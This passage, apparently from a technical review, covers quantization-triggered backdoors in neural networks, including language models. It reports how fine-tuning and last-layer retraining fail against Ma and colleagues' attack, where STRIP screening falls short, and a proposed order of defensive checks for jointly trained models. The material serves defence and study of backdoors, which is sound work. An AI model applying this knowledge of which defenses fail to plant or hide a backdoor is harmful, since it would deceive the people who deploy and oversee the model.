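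| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8 bits | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | Tiny ImageNet, 8 bits | Tiny ImageNet, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 1.7 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 94.4 |
| Hong and colleagues | 3.1 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | 99.0 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 |

Fine-tuning did nothing against Ma and colleagues' attack. Li and colleagues suggest that the model already classifies clean images well, so training on more of them barely changes the neurons behind the backdoor. Rounding can then erase those small changes. Adding noise changes every weight, including those at a boundary, which may be why it can work against this attack when fine-tuning fails.

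Even when fine-tuning works, it can lower clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet at 8 bits, the clean accuracy of the model with Hong and colleagues' backdoor fell from 54.6% to 48.5%. Fine-tuning also requires labelled data and enough computing power to train the whole model. Hong and colleagues point out that an owner with those resources could train a low-precision model from scratch instead.

Retraining only the last layer takes less compute but is less effective. Hong and colleagues adapted a backdoored Tiny ImageNet model to CIFAR-10 this way, and the new model classified 70% of images containing the trigger as birds. The trigger still controlled most of the answers, although bird was not the class the attacker had chosen.

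An owner who repairs a model at full precision could then quantize it with EFRAP or activation correction. Both are designed to reproduce the full-precision model's outputs, in this case those of the repaired model. This might preserve changes that ordinary rounding would erase, but matching outputs on clean images may not preserve a change that affects outputs only when the trigger is present. The published tests of both methods start with backdoors that are inactive at full precision, so they do not show whether a repair would survive quantization.

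### An order of checks for a jointly trained model

No study described here has tested a full sequence of checks on a jointly trained model, but the separate results support this order:

1. During training, the server operator limits the size of updates and looks for suspicious ones, for example by comparing participants' masks. An operator who uses secure aggregation may have to rely on the later checks.
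2. Participants test the finished model at full precision. They are well placed to do this because they have copies of the model and clean data, which the server may lack. Several participants should test it independently, since one of them may be the attacker.
3. If they find a backdoor, participants whom the others trust repair the model and test it again. Reopening training to everyone would give the attacker another chance.
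4. Whoever compresses the model starts from the approved file and uses EFRAP or activation correction for an image classifier, or ReQOR for a language model. A participant can supply the small set of unlabelled images or ordinary prompts.
5. Somebody else repeats the compression with a separate, trusted copy of the software and the same data and settings. If the results differ in a way that ordinary randomness can't explain, someone may have tampered with the tool or the file.
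6. Participants or an outside tester examine the compressed model in its final form. They may need an emulator like Ma and colleagues' to run it quickly enough, and a substitute gradient for tools such as Neural Cleanse. If anyone later changes the weights or the format, the tester has to repeat this check.
7. The organisation that runs the model screens inputs while it is in use, with STRIP for an image classifier. This can catch triggers that the earlier tests missed, although STRIP also failed against Ma and colleagues' backdoor for images from a single class.
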